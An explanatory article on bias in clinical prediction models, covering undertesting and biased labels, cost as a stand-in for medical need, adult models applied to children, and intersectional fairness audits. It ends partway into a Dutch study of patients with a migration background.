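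Simulations in which sick and healthy patients are perfectly separable can also make undertesting look less harmful than it is. Healthy patients in these simulations never have a positive label, so with unlimited data a flexible model could learn to rank every sick patient above every healthy one from only the 5% of cases that random testing found. Real patients with a true risk of 30% would appear to have a risk of 1.5% if only 5% of their cases were labelled. A model that could distinguish them from fully tested patients would rank them below fully tested patients with a risk of 10%.

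The assumption that doctors test everyone whose risk exceeds a threshold is also doubtful when access is poor. A patient who can't pay for a visit may go untested however sick she is, so the labels may miss severe cases as well as mild ones. Chang and colleagues expect their assumptions to hold only partially and say it is unclear to what extent.

A model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still be miscalibrated for one of them. If testing misses 40% of cases in group 2 at every level of risk, and the model can identify the group, every score in that group will be 40% too low, but the group's AUC will not change because the order of the scores stays the same.

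### Testing rates in two hospitals

Chang and colleagues also looked for disparate censorship in records of 417,923 admissions of Black and White patients to a Boston hospital. Doctors ordered a complete blood count in 73.7% of White patients' admissions and 68.2% of Black patients' admissions. For blood cultures, which detect bacteria in the blood, the rates were 15.2% and 13.0%. The comparison did not adjust for age or symptoms, so it establishes disparate censorship but not that Black patients were undertested.

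A follow-up by Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias in AI*, made a closer comparison using 336,824 emergency department visits to the same Boston hospital and 541,310 to a university hospital in Michigan. The researchers paired visits by Black patients with visits by White patients of the same age and sex who had the same main complaint and triage score (the urgency rating a nurse gives on arrival). The pairs included 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan.

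| Test | Black patients' rate minus White patients', Boston | Black patients' rate minus White patients', Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | −1.7 points | −2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | −1.5 points | −1.9 points |
| Blood culture | −0.9 points | −0.7 points |
| Troponin, a sign of heart damage | +2.1 points | +2.2 points |

Before matching, the gap in blood count testing at the Boston hospital was 9.1 points, so most of it reflected differences in who came to the emergency department and why. White patients there had a median age of 55, compared with 46 for Black patients, and nurses rated White patients' cases as more urgent on average.

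The remaining differences could come from different risks rather than undertesting, because the researchers matched patients on age, complaint and triage score but not on other illnesses or medical history. For example, Black patients might have had more troponin tests because more of them had high blood pressure or diabetes. The data also can't show which testing rate was right. Doctors may have ordered too few blood counts for Black patients or too many for White patients.

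Some of the testing gap is related to hospital admission. In the matched Boston visits, doctors admitted 37.7% of White patients and 35.0% of Black patients, and some testing differences narrowed when the researchers compared only admitted patients or only discharged ones. But if doctors are biased in deciding whom to admit, comparing patients within these groups would hide part of the gap. Triage scores could also be biased, although leaving them out of the matching gave similar results.

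The differences are much smaller than the one in the infection example. In the matched Boston visits, doctors ordered blood cultures for 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients. If the number of infections found fell in proportion to the number of tests, labels that captured 90 of every 100 infections among White patients would capture 83 of every 100 among Black patients. The real difference could be smaller if doctors mainly skipped patients who seemed unlikely to be infected. The study included only people who had reached an emergency department, so it can't measure how many others went untested because they stayed at home.

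### Spending as a stand-in for need

Labels can also be wrong even when every patient has one. Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing help and appointments. To choose patients, they must measure need. Illness is hard to summarise in one number, but insurance claims already record the cost of each patient's care, so developers often train models to predict spending instead.

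The best-known study of this practice is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). It examined a commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. By industry estimates, such algorithms were applied to about 200 million Americans a year. For its programme, the hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

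The researchers had both the algorithm's scores and the patients' medical records, which outsiders rarely get for a commercial product, so they could compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more active chronic conditions than White patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. A White patient could therefore qualify for help when a sicker Black patient did not.

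The averages for the whole sample suggest why:

| Average per patient per year | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients but cost only 12% more. They also had fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits, which suggests poorer access to routine care. All the patients were insured, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a 2024 reanalysis of the case, attributes the difference to unequal access, which makes White patients more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities.

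In its account of the study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) notes that the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. A developer who checked its predictions against its own labels would have found little wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the model would also have passed a conventional test of whether cost is a valid measure, since cost reliably records how much care people use. But when some people can't get care, cost is a poor measure of how much they need.

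The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients* reports that the algorithm's manufacturer, the health services company Optum, then repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

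The main remedy was to change the label. According to a summary by NIHCM, a health research foundation, the bias fell significantly when the model used patients' health as well as their spending. The researchers were working with the developer on a fix when Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* covered the study, so the 2019 figures may not describe later versions of the product.

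Later work has looked for ways to detect a bad label before a model goes into use. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a tool called AEquity on three possible labels: total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. It reports that the tool could identify the least biased label using a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

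Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, also uses past spending to set payments to private health plans. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Medicare Study Shows Fair Payments for Diverse Populations Are Possible* (2025), a study found that changing the payment formulas could reduce racial and ethnic disparities without disrupting the system as a whole.

Replacing cost with a count of diagnoses brings back the problem of unequal testing. A chronic condition is counted only after a doctor has found and recorded it, so the difference between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions may be smaller than the true difference if more of the Black patients' illnesses were undiagnosed.

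## How access-driven differences compare with physiological ones

Some differences between patient groups, such as those between children and adults, are physiological and would remain even if everyone could see a doctor when they needed to. Like differences caused by unequal access, they can change P(X) or P(Y|X). The two kinds differ in how long they last, how much of the patient's information remains in the record, and what a hospital should do about them.

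### Heart rate in infants and adults

Bae, Kim and Lee (2020), in *Distribution of Pediatric Vital Signs in the Emergency Department*, calculated reference ranges from 1.45 million heart rate readings of patients under 16 with a normal body temperature in Korean emergency departments. The table shows some of these ranges, in beats per minute. At each age, 5% of children have a heart rate below the 5th centile and 5% have one above the 95th.

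| Age | 5th centile | Median | 95th centile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 106 | 139 | 171 |
| 2 years | 91 | 118 | 145 |
| 6 years | 79 | 104 | 129 |
| 15 years | 60 | 85 | 110 |

A heart rate of 139 beats per minute is average for a two-month-old but above the 99th centile, 120, for a 15-year-old. A resting adult's heart normally beats 60 to 100 times a minute, so a doctor who found a rate of 139 would look for bleeding, infection or a heart problem.

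Suppose that among emergency patients with a heart rate of 140, 2% of infants and 30% of adults have a life-threatening illness. If heart rate is the model's only covariate, the groups differ in P(Y|X). If 60% of the training patients with this heart rate are infants, the model will predict a risk of 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 30% = 13.2% for every patient with this heart rate. That is more than six times the true risk for infants and less than half the true risk for adults.

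Adding age to the covariates removes the conditional difference, because a patient's exact age already determines whether she is a child. The groups then differ only in P(X), but their ages do not overlap. A model trained only on adults has no data on infants, and reweighting the training patients can't help because none of them are infants. Resting heart rate changes little with age in adults, so a straight line fitted to them and extended back to two months might put the normal rate near 80 beats per minute, about 60 too low.

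Even these reference ranges depend partly on where doctors take the measurements. Bae and colleagues found that 12.9% of the children had heart rates above the upper limit in one widely used resuscitation guideline, and 14.5% had heart rates above the limit in another. Fear and pain can speed up a child's heart, and some earlier ranges came from healthy or sleeping children. Still, heart rate fell from birth to early adolescence in both the Korean data and three earlier studies.

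### Adult models used on children

Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, tested how well chest X-ray models transfer to younger patients. They further trained each of eight existing image models on 11,894 X-rays of adults and, at this stage, none of children. The models had to recognise pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung tumours, other diseases and the absence of any finding. The researchers then compared each model's AUC, averaged over these five labels, on new adult patients and on children.

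Every model's AUC was at least 0.10 lower for children than for adults. The best model had an AUC of about 0.93 for adults and 0.79 for children. Results on adults also predicted the size of the drop poorly. When the researchers retrained only the final layer of the BioViL-T model, its AUC was 0.81 for adults and 0.39 for children, which is worse than guessing. Retraining the whole model on the same adult images raised its AUC for children to 0.68.

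The adult and child images came from different datasets, so age may not explain the whole drop. Three radiologists read each adult training image, and the researchers counted a disease as present if any of the three reported it. Only one radiologist read each child's image. Some diseases were also rare among the children, which makes the averages less reliable.

*Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a wider review, reached a similar conclusion. It found 20 studies that applied adult models to children without adapting them, and all but two reported worse performance. In one of these studies, a lung nodule detector found 95.5% of nodules in adults and 53.1% in children. The children's nodules had an average diameter of 5.4 mm, compared with 11.0 mm in the adults, so part of the gap probably came from nodule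 size, since small nodules are hard to find in adults too.

The youngest children usually had the worst results, as expected if lack of overlap is the problem. One study in the review scored how closely a model's outline of the lungs matched the correct one, from 0 to 1. The adult model scored 0.37 for children under 2, 0.83 for those aged 2 to 11 and 0.94 for those aged 11 to 18. Adapting it to children's lung shapes raised the score for the under-2s to 0.86 but made almost no difference for the oldest group.

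Training on children's images often closes the gap between children and adults. In another reviewed study, a model trained on adult CT scans outlined the organs of children aged 2 and under with scores between 0.07 and 0.65. Training on scans from both adults and children produced scores of at least 0.79 for every organ and age group, with no significant loss of accuracy in adults. Changing only the decision threshold was less effective. A chest X-ray tool detected half of the collapsed lungs in children aged 2 and under at the adult threshold, and 60% at a threshold chosen for children.

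### Why there is so little data on children

Developers have fewer records of children partly because children are less often seriously ill, but some developers also choose to exclude them. *TEDDY* (Neeley, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model called Curiosity, which the records company Epic trained on data from 118 million patients. Its developers left children out because they thought children's care differs too much from that of adults. Of 181 public collections of medical images, 3.3% contain only children and another 14.4% mix children with adults.

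Regulators do not always ensure that AI devices for children are validated on data from children. Laborie and colleagues cite an analysis of 149 AI devices labelled for use in children in 2024. Developers had validated 28 of them on data that included children and 22 on adults alone. There was no information on validation for the other 99.

Neeley and colleagues trained a small model on the diagnoses of 1.6 million patients at one Texas children's hospital. Across 797 conditions, it predicted a child's first recorded diagnosis with a median AUC of 0.72. A single hospital can therefore hold enough data for a useful model, at least for ranking patients by risk. These records also have gaps, because children with complex illnesses visit a major centre only occasionally and get most of their care from local doctors, whose notes rarely reach the hospital.

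Adult models therefore perform poorly on children both because children's bodies differ from adults' and because developers trained the models without children's data. A lack of training data could equally affect an immigrant community whose members rarely appear in a hospital's records.

### The two kinds of difference side by side

The table compares a typical case of each kind.

| | Age-related physiology | Unequal access to care |
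|---|---|---|
| Cause | Growth and ageing | Cost, insurance, distance, language, treatment by providers |
| Change over time | Predictable as a child grows | Can change within a few years, for instance after a new law |
| Variation between places | Usually small | Often large |
| Effect on P(X) | Different heart rates and organ sizes | Later-stage disease, fewer visits and tests |
| Effect on P(Y\|X) | Large if the model lacks age | Appears when records omit severity or missed care |
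| Loss of information | Small if doctors record age and take measurements | Often large, because nobody took the measurements |
| Main remedy | Paediatric data, with age as a covariate | Better access, and in the meantime better records |

The loss of information is the most important difference for a developer. Age is in nearly every record, and a doctor who knows a patient's age and heart rate has most of what she needs to judge whether the rate is normal. Insurance status is much less informative. Suppose two uninsured women have no recorded blood pressure, and their actual blood pressures are 155/95 and 118/76. A model that uses insurance status can raise both women's risk scores to match the average risk of uninsured patients. That improves calibration for the group, but the model still can't distinguish the woman with high blood pressure from the other.

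The remedies also have different aims. Infants' hearts normally beat faster than adults' and don't need to be slowed, so a good paediatric model accounts for the difference. A model that adapts perfectly to late diagnosis in a poor neighbourhood may be useful, but patients there would still be better off with an earlier diagnosis.

### The Institute of Medicine's definition of a disparity

Whether a difference between groups harms a model is a separate question from whether the difference is unfair. A widely used definition, from the Institute of Medicine's 2003 report *Unequal Treatment*, describes a healthcare disparity as a racial or ethnic difference in the quality of care that is not due to access, clinical need, patients' preferences or the appropriateness of the treatment.

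Under this definition, it is a disparity if doctors offer heart operations less often to equally sick patients from one group, but not if that group has fewer operations because fewer of its members have blocked arteries. A difference that reflects patients' preferences is not a disparity either, provided the patients fully and accurately understood their options. If a patient refuses surgery because nobody explained it in a language she speaks, her refusal may contribute to a disparity.

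The definition excludes differences in access, in keeping with Congress's request that the Institute look for differences that insurance and ability to pay did not explain. Read literally, it does not count it as a healthcare disparity when an uninsured woman never gets a diabetes test. *Race/Ethnicity, insurance, income and access to care* attributes a broader definition to the Institute, one that covers differences in access as well as treatment. The National Academies returned to the subject in a 2024 report, which Axios' *Health inequities haven't improved in last two decades, report says* (2024) quotes as tracing unequal access to structural inequities in how Americans pay for care.

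The narrower definition suits a study of doctors' decisions because it compares patients who have the same needs and have reached the same clinic. It works poorly for judging whether a risk model is fair, because much of the harm may involve people who never reached a clinic.

Clinical need can also be hard to separate from past access. *Associations of Individual- and Neighborhood-Level Factors with Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, a study of how promptly people learn they have dementia, follows the Institute's definition by adjusting for age, gender, other illnesses, cognition and limits on daily activities, which makes the groups clinically comparable. But if poor access caused some of those other illnesses, adjusting for them could remove part of the effect of earlier unfairness.

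### Why adjusting for age differs from adjusting for insurance

Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, divides covariates into allowable and non-allowable ones. An allowable covariate is one whose effect on the outcome researchers consider fair, so they remove it before measuring the disparity. They leave in the effects of non-allowable covariates because those effects are part of the injustice they want to measure. With V for the allowable covariates and Y = 1 for patients with the outcome, the adjusted gap between two groups is:

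Gap = Σ_v [P(Y = 1 | A = 1, V = v) − P(Y = 1 | A = 2, V = v)] × P(V = v)

This compares the groups at each value of V, then averages the differences over the whole population. It requires overlap, because researchers can't compare two groups at an age found in only one of them.

Jackson's main example is control of high blood pressure. Black patients in the United States are typically younger than White patients, and blood pressure is harder to control in older people. The following numbers are invented, and the groups are the same size.

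| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share under 60 | 40% | 80% |
| Controlled blood pressure, under 60 | 70% | 60% |
| Controlled blood pressure, 60 and over | 50% | 40% |
| Controlled blood pressure, all ages | 58% | 56% |
| Controlled blood pressure, adjusted for age | 62% | 52% |

Black patients do 10 percentage points worse than White patients of the same age, but the unadjusted gap is only 2 points because the Black patients are younger on average.

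Suppose that, in both groups, 60% of insured patients and 40% of uninsured patients have controlled blood pressure. If 90% of White patients and 70% of Black patients have insurance, the overall rates of control are 58% and 54%. Adjusting for insurance removes this gap, but 46% of Black patients still have uncontrolled blood pressure.

Adjusting for age and adjusting for insurance use the same formula but have different moral meanings. A patient's age is not an injustice, and comparing patients of the same age shows the barriers they face more clearly. Whether a patient has insurance depends on laws, employers and prices, so adjusting for it treats the distribution of insurance as acceptable, or at least as somebody else's responsibility. *Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions* (Jackson, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument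 about socioeconomic status. Black patients more often live in neighbourhoods with few pharmacies or healthy food shops, and comparing patients of equal socioeconomic status would remove much of the effect of those barriers from the measured disparity.

However, a covariate shouldn't be allowed just because society can't change it. Jackson points out that society can respond to fixed traits, for instance by developing cancer drugs for particular genetic profiles. If it fails to do so for a disadvantaged group, the resulting gap in health may be unjust even though the trait is inborn.

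The choice of what to adjust for also depends on the purpose of the measurement. If a regulator ranked clinics by their patients' blood pressure control without adjusting for existing illnesses, clinics that serve sicker communities would look worse and might start avoiding complicated patients. A researcher studying the whole country could reasonably choose not to adjust for the same illnesses, because the country had some control over who became ill. These rules cover how to measure a disparity, and a developer can still have good reasons to use a non-allowable covariate as a model input.

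### When a social cause changes the body

Years of untreated high blood pressure can thicken a patient's heart, which a doctor can see on a scan. This physiological change raises the patient's risk of heart failure whatever caused it. Jackson notes that Black Americans more often face barriers to care, such as lack of insurance, and so arrive at a first visit with more chronic conditions. Some researchers argue that chronic stress from discrimination and money worries also wears down the body, partly by keeping blood pressure and stress hormones high.

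Some differences are both access-driven and physiological. Calling them "physiological" describes how they raise a patient's risk but not how they arose. A heart that thickened for lack of earlier treatment, for example, has a social cause, but the damage may be permanent, and getting insurance now will not reverse it. A model should treat the thickened heart like any other physiological covariate because it affects the patient's risk, but a government should still treat it as a result of unequal access, since earlier treatment could prevent it in the next generation of patients.

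### When the instrument is the problem

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood from the light that passes through a finger. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and many devices tend to read too high on darker skin. Suppose a hospital gives extra oxygen to patients whose reading is below 90%. A Black patient with a true level of 88% and a reading of 91% will not get it, even if she is well insured and already in a hospital bed.

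Skin pigment is physiological, but it doesn't make low oxygen any less dangerous. The harm comes from a pulse oximeter that was poorly calibrated for darker skin. Two groups could have the same risk at every true oxygen level and still differ in P(Y|X), because the recorded oxygen level, X, is wrong for one of them. A developer who checked only for missing values would not find this error, because every reading is present. The best remedy is a better device, tested on people with a wide range of skin tones. Adjusting the readings by race would be a crude correction because skin tone varies widely within racial groups.

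Researchers can measure this error directly. *The Target Study* (Jackson, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) describes tests in which researchers lower the blood oxygen of healthy volunteers so they can compare a device's readings across people at the same true level. Hospital records allow this comparison only for patients who also had blood drawn from an artery, and doctors choose who gets that test.

### Genetic variants that differ in frequency between groups

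Suppose a genetic variant raises the risk of a disease from 10% to 20%, and 20% of one ancestry group and 5% of another carry it. If the records contain no genetic data, patients with identical records have an average risk of 12% in the first group and 10.5% in the second, which is a conditional difference. If the records include the variant, the groups differ in P(X) instead, and a single rule works for both.

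Group membership is a poor substitute for the variant. A model that used group membership would give everyone in the first group a risk of 12%, when four-fifths of them have a risk of 10% and the rest have a risk of 20%. The race terms that some laboratories have used in equations that estimate kidney function raise a similar concern.

*Unequal Treatment* cites research in which racial groups responded differently to the heart drug enalapril, but it attributes such differences to the distribution of inherited traits rather than to race itself. It describes them as small compared with the benefits that most treatments have for everyone. Most of the disparities it reviewed involved treatments that work equally well across groups, so biology is unlikely to explain them.

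Access also matters here, because a model can use the inherited variant only if the patient has had a genetic test. If fewer patients in the first group can get tested, the missing results will turn part of the covariate difference back into a conditional difference.

### How far data can separate the causes

Suppose average blood pressure is 10 points higher in one group than in another. The whole gap could be inherited, or it could come entirely from missed treatment. If the hospital records only group, blood pressure and later strokes, the data could be identical in both cases. Adding a million patients would make the estimate of the gap more precise but would not help identify its cause. The heart failure model of Chiang and colleagues had the same limitation, since it could not distinguish sicker patients from patients whose readings differ at the same severity.

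Better labels can help show how much of a performance gap between patient groups comes from labelling errors. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) studied models that outline breast tumours on MRI scans and do worse for younger women. The dataset contained two outlines of each tumour, one by expert radiologists and one by a machine. The researchers trained a model on the expert outlines of 349 women from each of three age groups. The model's score was lower for women of about 40 and under than for women over 55, by 0.040 when measured against the expert outlines and by 0.056 when measured against the machine's. Faulty labels therefore made the gap look 40% larger than it was.

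The researchers then gave every age group the same numbers of easy and hard cases, and a gap of 0.036 remained. They concluded that tumours in younger women are intrinsically harder for a model to learn. Tumours in the youngest group were also 66% larger on average, which they link to research describing breast cancer in young women as more aggressive. But routine breast screening usually starts at 40 or later, so many younger women are diagnosed only after they or a doctor notice a lump. Later detection could therefore explain some of the size difference. The experiments separate label errors from image features, but they can't show why the images differ.

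Race is also hard to study experimentally because researchers can't assign it to patients. They can show doctors fictitious patients who are identical except for a randomly chosen race, and *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* describes such designs as easier to interpret than ordinary observational studies. These experiments can show whether doctors treat patients differently because of race, but not why two groups' blood pressures differ.

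Changes in access are more informative. Suppose the group with higher blood pressure gains insurance, the other group's coverage and blood pressure stay the same, and the gap narrows from 10 points to 6. If nothing else changed, lack of coverage had caused at least 4 points of the gap. The other 6 are not necessarily biological. Newly insured patients may still have no clinic nearby, some of the damage from earlier lack of care may be permanent, and poor diet or polluted air may continue to raise their blood pressure. Researchers would need to measure each of these causes to divide up the 6 points, and few hospital records contain them.

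## Differences among racial, ethnic, immigrant and intersectional groups

Two patients can miss the same blood glucose test for different reasons. An insured Black woman may skip it because she would have to pay a deductible, while a recent immigrant may not know enough English to book it. Both records then lack a glucose reading, but abolishing the deductible would help only the first patient.

Some barriers apply mainly to immigrants and the people close to them. *Immigration and Gender as Social Determinants of Mental Health*, which covers Latina and Latino people in the United States, lists language, immigration status and connections to immigrants as burdens on health. It also reports that immigration enforcement harms the wellbeing of US-born adults and children in immigrant communities. A citizen whose father could be deported might avoid a hospital that asks about her family. If the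 hospital records only citizenship, its data can't distinguish her from citizens who don't face this barrier.

### How barriers combine

One patient can face several barriers at once. Researchers study these combinations under the term intersectionality, which *Systems Connected to Inequities in Access to Kidney Transplantation* credits to Kimberlé Crenshaw. An intersectional group, such as Black women or Black transgender patients, is defined by two or more characteristics.

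Suppose 10% of White citizens put off care, compared with 16% of Black citizens and 22% of White noncitizens. If the two disadvantages simply added up, 28% of Black noncitizens would put off care (10 + 6 + 12). With R for the share of each group that puts off care, the departure from simple addition is:

Extra = R(Black noncitizens) − R(Black citizens) − R(White noncitizens) + R(White citizens)

If the true share among Black noncitizens were 35%, the extra would be 7 percentage points. The extra could also be negative. A patient who can't afford any visit never meets a dismissive doctor, so dismissal adds little to the barrier of cost. *Advancing Intersectional Discrimination Measures for Health Disparities Research* notes that the health of people in an intersectional group can be better or worse than their separate characteristics would predict, and gives high blood pressure among Black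 and Latina women as an example of an intersectional disparity. Researchers therefore have to measure the combined group directly.

### The research behind the claim about access

Chang and colleagues name three disadvantaged groups and cite one work for each. The titles of all three works include the word "health", and none includes "access".

The source cited for Black and Latinx patients is a 2009 article by Elizabeth Brondolo, Linda Gallo and Hector Myers that introduces a set of papers on racism and health. On access and care, the article links racism to less use of preventive services such as mammograms and cholesterol tests, and reports that doctors spend less time planning treatment with patients from some ethnic groups. On health itself, it reports higher rates of hypertension among Black Americans and describes research connecting experiences of racism to blood pressure and stress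 hormones. It also describes the evidence that racism affects health as being at an early stage as of 2009.

A 2021 article by Supriya Misra and colleagues examines structural racism and immigrant health. *Insufficient*, a review of research on immigrant communities of colour in the United States, reports that many immigrants arrive healthier than people born in the country but lose this advantage over time, and that immigrants of colour are more likely to have limited access to healthcare. A low risk score for a newly arrived patient with an almost empty record may therefore be correct. The same score could be badly wrong for someone who has lived in the country for fifteen years without seeing a doctor, and a hospital can't distinguish the two patients if it doesn't record when they arrived in the country.

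Chang and colleagues cite a 2020 article by Elle Lett, Nadia Dowshen and Kellan Baker on health inequities among Black gender minorities, meaning Black people whose gender differs from the sex recorded at their birth. Poorer health in this group would be a covariate disparity, but it would not establish that missed care was the cause. People in this group can face access problems that other Black patients don't. For example, if a clinic invites only patients registered as female to cervical screening, a transgender man registered as male won't get an invitation.

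The three works give more support to the broad claim that structural inequality makes groups' covariates differ than to the narrower claim that unequal access to care does. Most research on the subject also comes from the United States and can't easily isolate causes. *Structural racism as a fundamental cause of health inequities* reviewed 83 studies, 78 of them from the United States, and the most common design was an observational cohort.

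In their theory, Chang and colleagues divide patients into two groups that do not overlap. They did not test how their results apply to overlapping groups, and leave that to future work.

### What broad categories hide

Brondolo and her co-authors noted in 2009 that Puerto Ricans have relatively high rates of premature death, while Cubans are healthier than other Latino groups. Most records would list both groups as "Hispanic".

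Suppose a demographic category contains equal numbers of patients from two communities, all with similar records, and a model predicts a 10% risk for each of them. If the true risk is 14% in the first community and 6% in the second, 10% of the patients overall will have the outcome, and the model will look perfectly calibrated for the category. A hospital that invites patients with scores above 12% will invite nobody from the first community, although their true risk should qualify them all.

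An auditor can identify Black women in any records that include race and sex, but can't divide Asian patients into Vietnamese, Indian and Chinese groups unless patients were asked for that detail. Birthplace and years in the country might separate patients with different access to care better than ethnicity does, but asking for them could frighten away people who worry about immigration enforcement.

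### When two audits miss one group

Most patients at a hypothetical veterans' hospital are men. The hospital uses a model to detect heart disease in 1,000 patients who have it, and accepts a gap in sensitivity of up to 5 percentage points.

| Group | Patients with heart disease | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Black patients | 100 | 68 | 68% |
| All White patients | 900 | 648 | 72% |
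| All women | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| All men | 800 | 576 | 72% |
| Black women | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Black men | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| White women | 180 | 132 | 73% |
| White men | 720 | 516 | 72% |

The model passes the audits by race and by gender, with gaps of 4 and 2 points respectively. Yet it fails to detect heart disease in 12 of the 20 Black women who have it. There are too few of these women to lower the average much for all Black patients or for all women.

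A sample of 20 Black women with heart disease is too small for a precise estimate of the model's sensitivity. If the model flags 8 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%, which is still clearly below the sensitivity for everyone else. If there were only five such women and the model flagged two, the interval would run from 12% to 77%, and the auditor couldn't tell whether the model performed worse for them.

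Detecting smaller gaps takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 70% and 60%, an auditor needs about 350 patients with the condition in each group. If 5% of patients have the condition, the auditor needs about 7,000 patients per group. Each added characteristic also multiplies the number of groups, so combining five racial categories, three gender categories and two immigration statuses produces thirty groups.

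### Intersectional audits of real models

In *FairLogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) introduced a software toolkit that compares a model's errors across intersectional groups. They tried it on a model that predicts which people in the All of Us programme will need glaucoma surgery within six months of diagnosis. Of the 3,880 participants in the cohort, 726 had surgery.

| Group | Patients in the test set | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
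|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 170 | 66% | 39% |
| Black men | 130 | 72% | 43% |
| White women | 238 | 78% | 28% |
| White men | 247 | 45% | 32% |

The model missed the largest share of cases among White men. Sensitivity was higher for women than for men among White patients, but the reverse was true among Black patients. An audit by gender alone would have given sensitivities of 72% for women and 56% for men, which don't describe Black women or Black men well.

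These figures are uncertain. If 19% of each group had surgery, as in the whole cohort, the test set would include about 24 cases among Black men and 46 among White men. The 95% confidence intervals would then be roughly 54 to 90% for Black men and 31 to 59% for White men. The test set also contains 835 men and women, more than the expected 776 (a fifth of 3,880). The researchers increased the number of records from underrepresented patients, and if they copied records before splitting the data, some patients could appear in both the training and test sets.

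In *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (2026), the same researchers rebuilt two published models with All of Us data. One predicts strokes within two years in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Its original developers had tried to make it fair by tuning it to reduce differences in AUC between subgroups and choosing a separate threshold for each. The table gives the largest gap between any two groups, in percentage points.

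| Model and measure | By race | By gender | By race and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma surgery, sensitivity | 8.0 | 16.6 | 33.2 |
| Glaucoma surgery, false positive rate | 10.3 | 1.3 | 14.6 |
| Stroke, sensitivity | 1.8 | 3.2 | 9.4 |
| Stroke, false positive rate | 10.1 | 1.3 | 10.3 |

The other model predicts bleeding in people who take SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant. Of 12,850 participants, 667 bled within 90 days. The researchers tested two types of model on all participants and on users of each of four drugs. False positive rates were similar across groups, but sensitivity often varied widely, especially between intersectional groups.

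Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. The sensitivity for all women is an average of the sensitivities for Black and White women, so it must lie between them. When both audits cover the same patients, the largest gap between combined groups is therefore at least as large as the largest gap by race or gender alone.

Chance widens the gap further. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 60% for everyone, and the test set has 160 cases, 40 in each of four combined groups. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 6 points between two groups of 80, and about 16 points between the best and worst of the four groups of 40. A larger intersectional gap alone is therefore not evidence that a model treats a combined group worse.

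### Comparing gaps with randomized groups

FairLogue includes a test for this problem, based on earlier work by Wastvedt and colleagues. The test keeps the model fixed, randomly reassigns patients' group labels, so that a Black woman may be labeled a White man, and recalculates the differences in error rates between groups. It repeats this many times (200 in the glaucoma study), then compares the original differences with those from random labels and reports an unfairness value, or u-value. A u-value near zero means that random labels produce differences about as large as the real labels do.

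The u-values were near zero for the glaucoma and stroke models. For the SSRI models, the average u-values were zero for positive predictions but ranged from 0.14 to 0.315 for negative predictions, above the researchers' own limit of 0.1. Souligne and Subbian put less weight on these higher values because the groups' confidence intervals overlapped. They conclude that most of the gaps they observed, including those in the SSRI models, were comparable to what random membership would produce. However, overlapping intervals are weak evidence of equality, because two groups can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap somewhat.

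The test helps prevent false alarms. If shuffled labels regularly produce a 30-point gap, a gap of that size isn't a good reason for a hospital to redesign its model. But a near-zero result can't show that a model is fair. Souligne and Subbian warn that u-values tend towards zero whenever group membership is only weakly related to the outcome, whatever the model does, and recommend reading u-values alongside the observed error rates.

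Small numbers can have the same effect. The SSRI data include 43 Asian participants who took citalopram. At the drug's 5% bleeding rate, only about two of them would have had a bleed. Even a model that missed every bleed in such a group could look no worse than chance.

Like any audit based on recorded outcomes, the test can't reveal cases that doctors never recorded. It also estimates error rates partly from a statistical model of the outcome, so it depends on the covariates capturing the relevant differences between groups. They are unlikely to do so when poor access has left gaps in the records.

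Souligne and Subbian suggest that the gaps probably reflect differences in covariates, such as other illnesses and income, rather than group membership itself. This may be true, but the test doesn't distinguish this explanation from chance. Even if it is true, the patients may still be worse off. If a model misses more strokes among Black women because their records are incomplete, it harms them just as much whether or not it uses race and gender.

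### Migration background in Dutch general practice

*Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias* (Parsons, Girwar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from the Netherlands, examined how each diagnosis contributes to a model's predictions. It used the 2016 records of 112,872 general practice patients to predict who would be admitted to hospital in 2017. Of these patients, 18,244 had what Dutch statistics then called a non-Western migration background.

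| | Dutch background | Non-Western background |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 46.5 | 42.7 |
| Low socioeconomic status | 8.0% | 28.5% |
| General practice visits per year | 3.40 | 3.62 |
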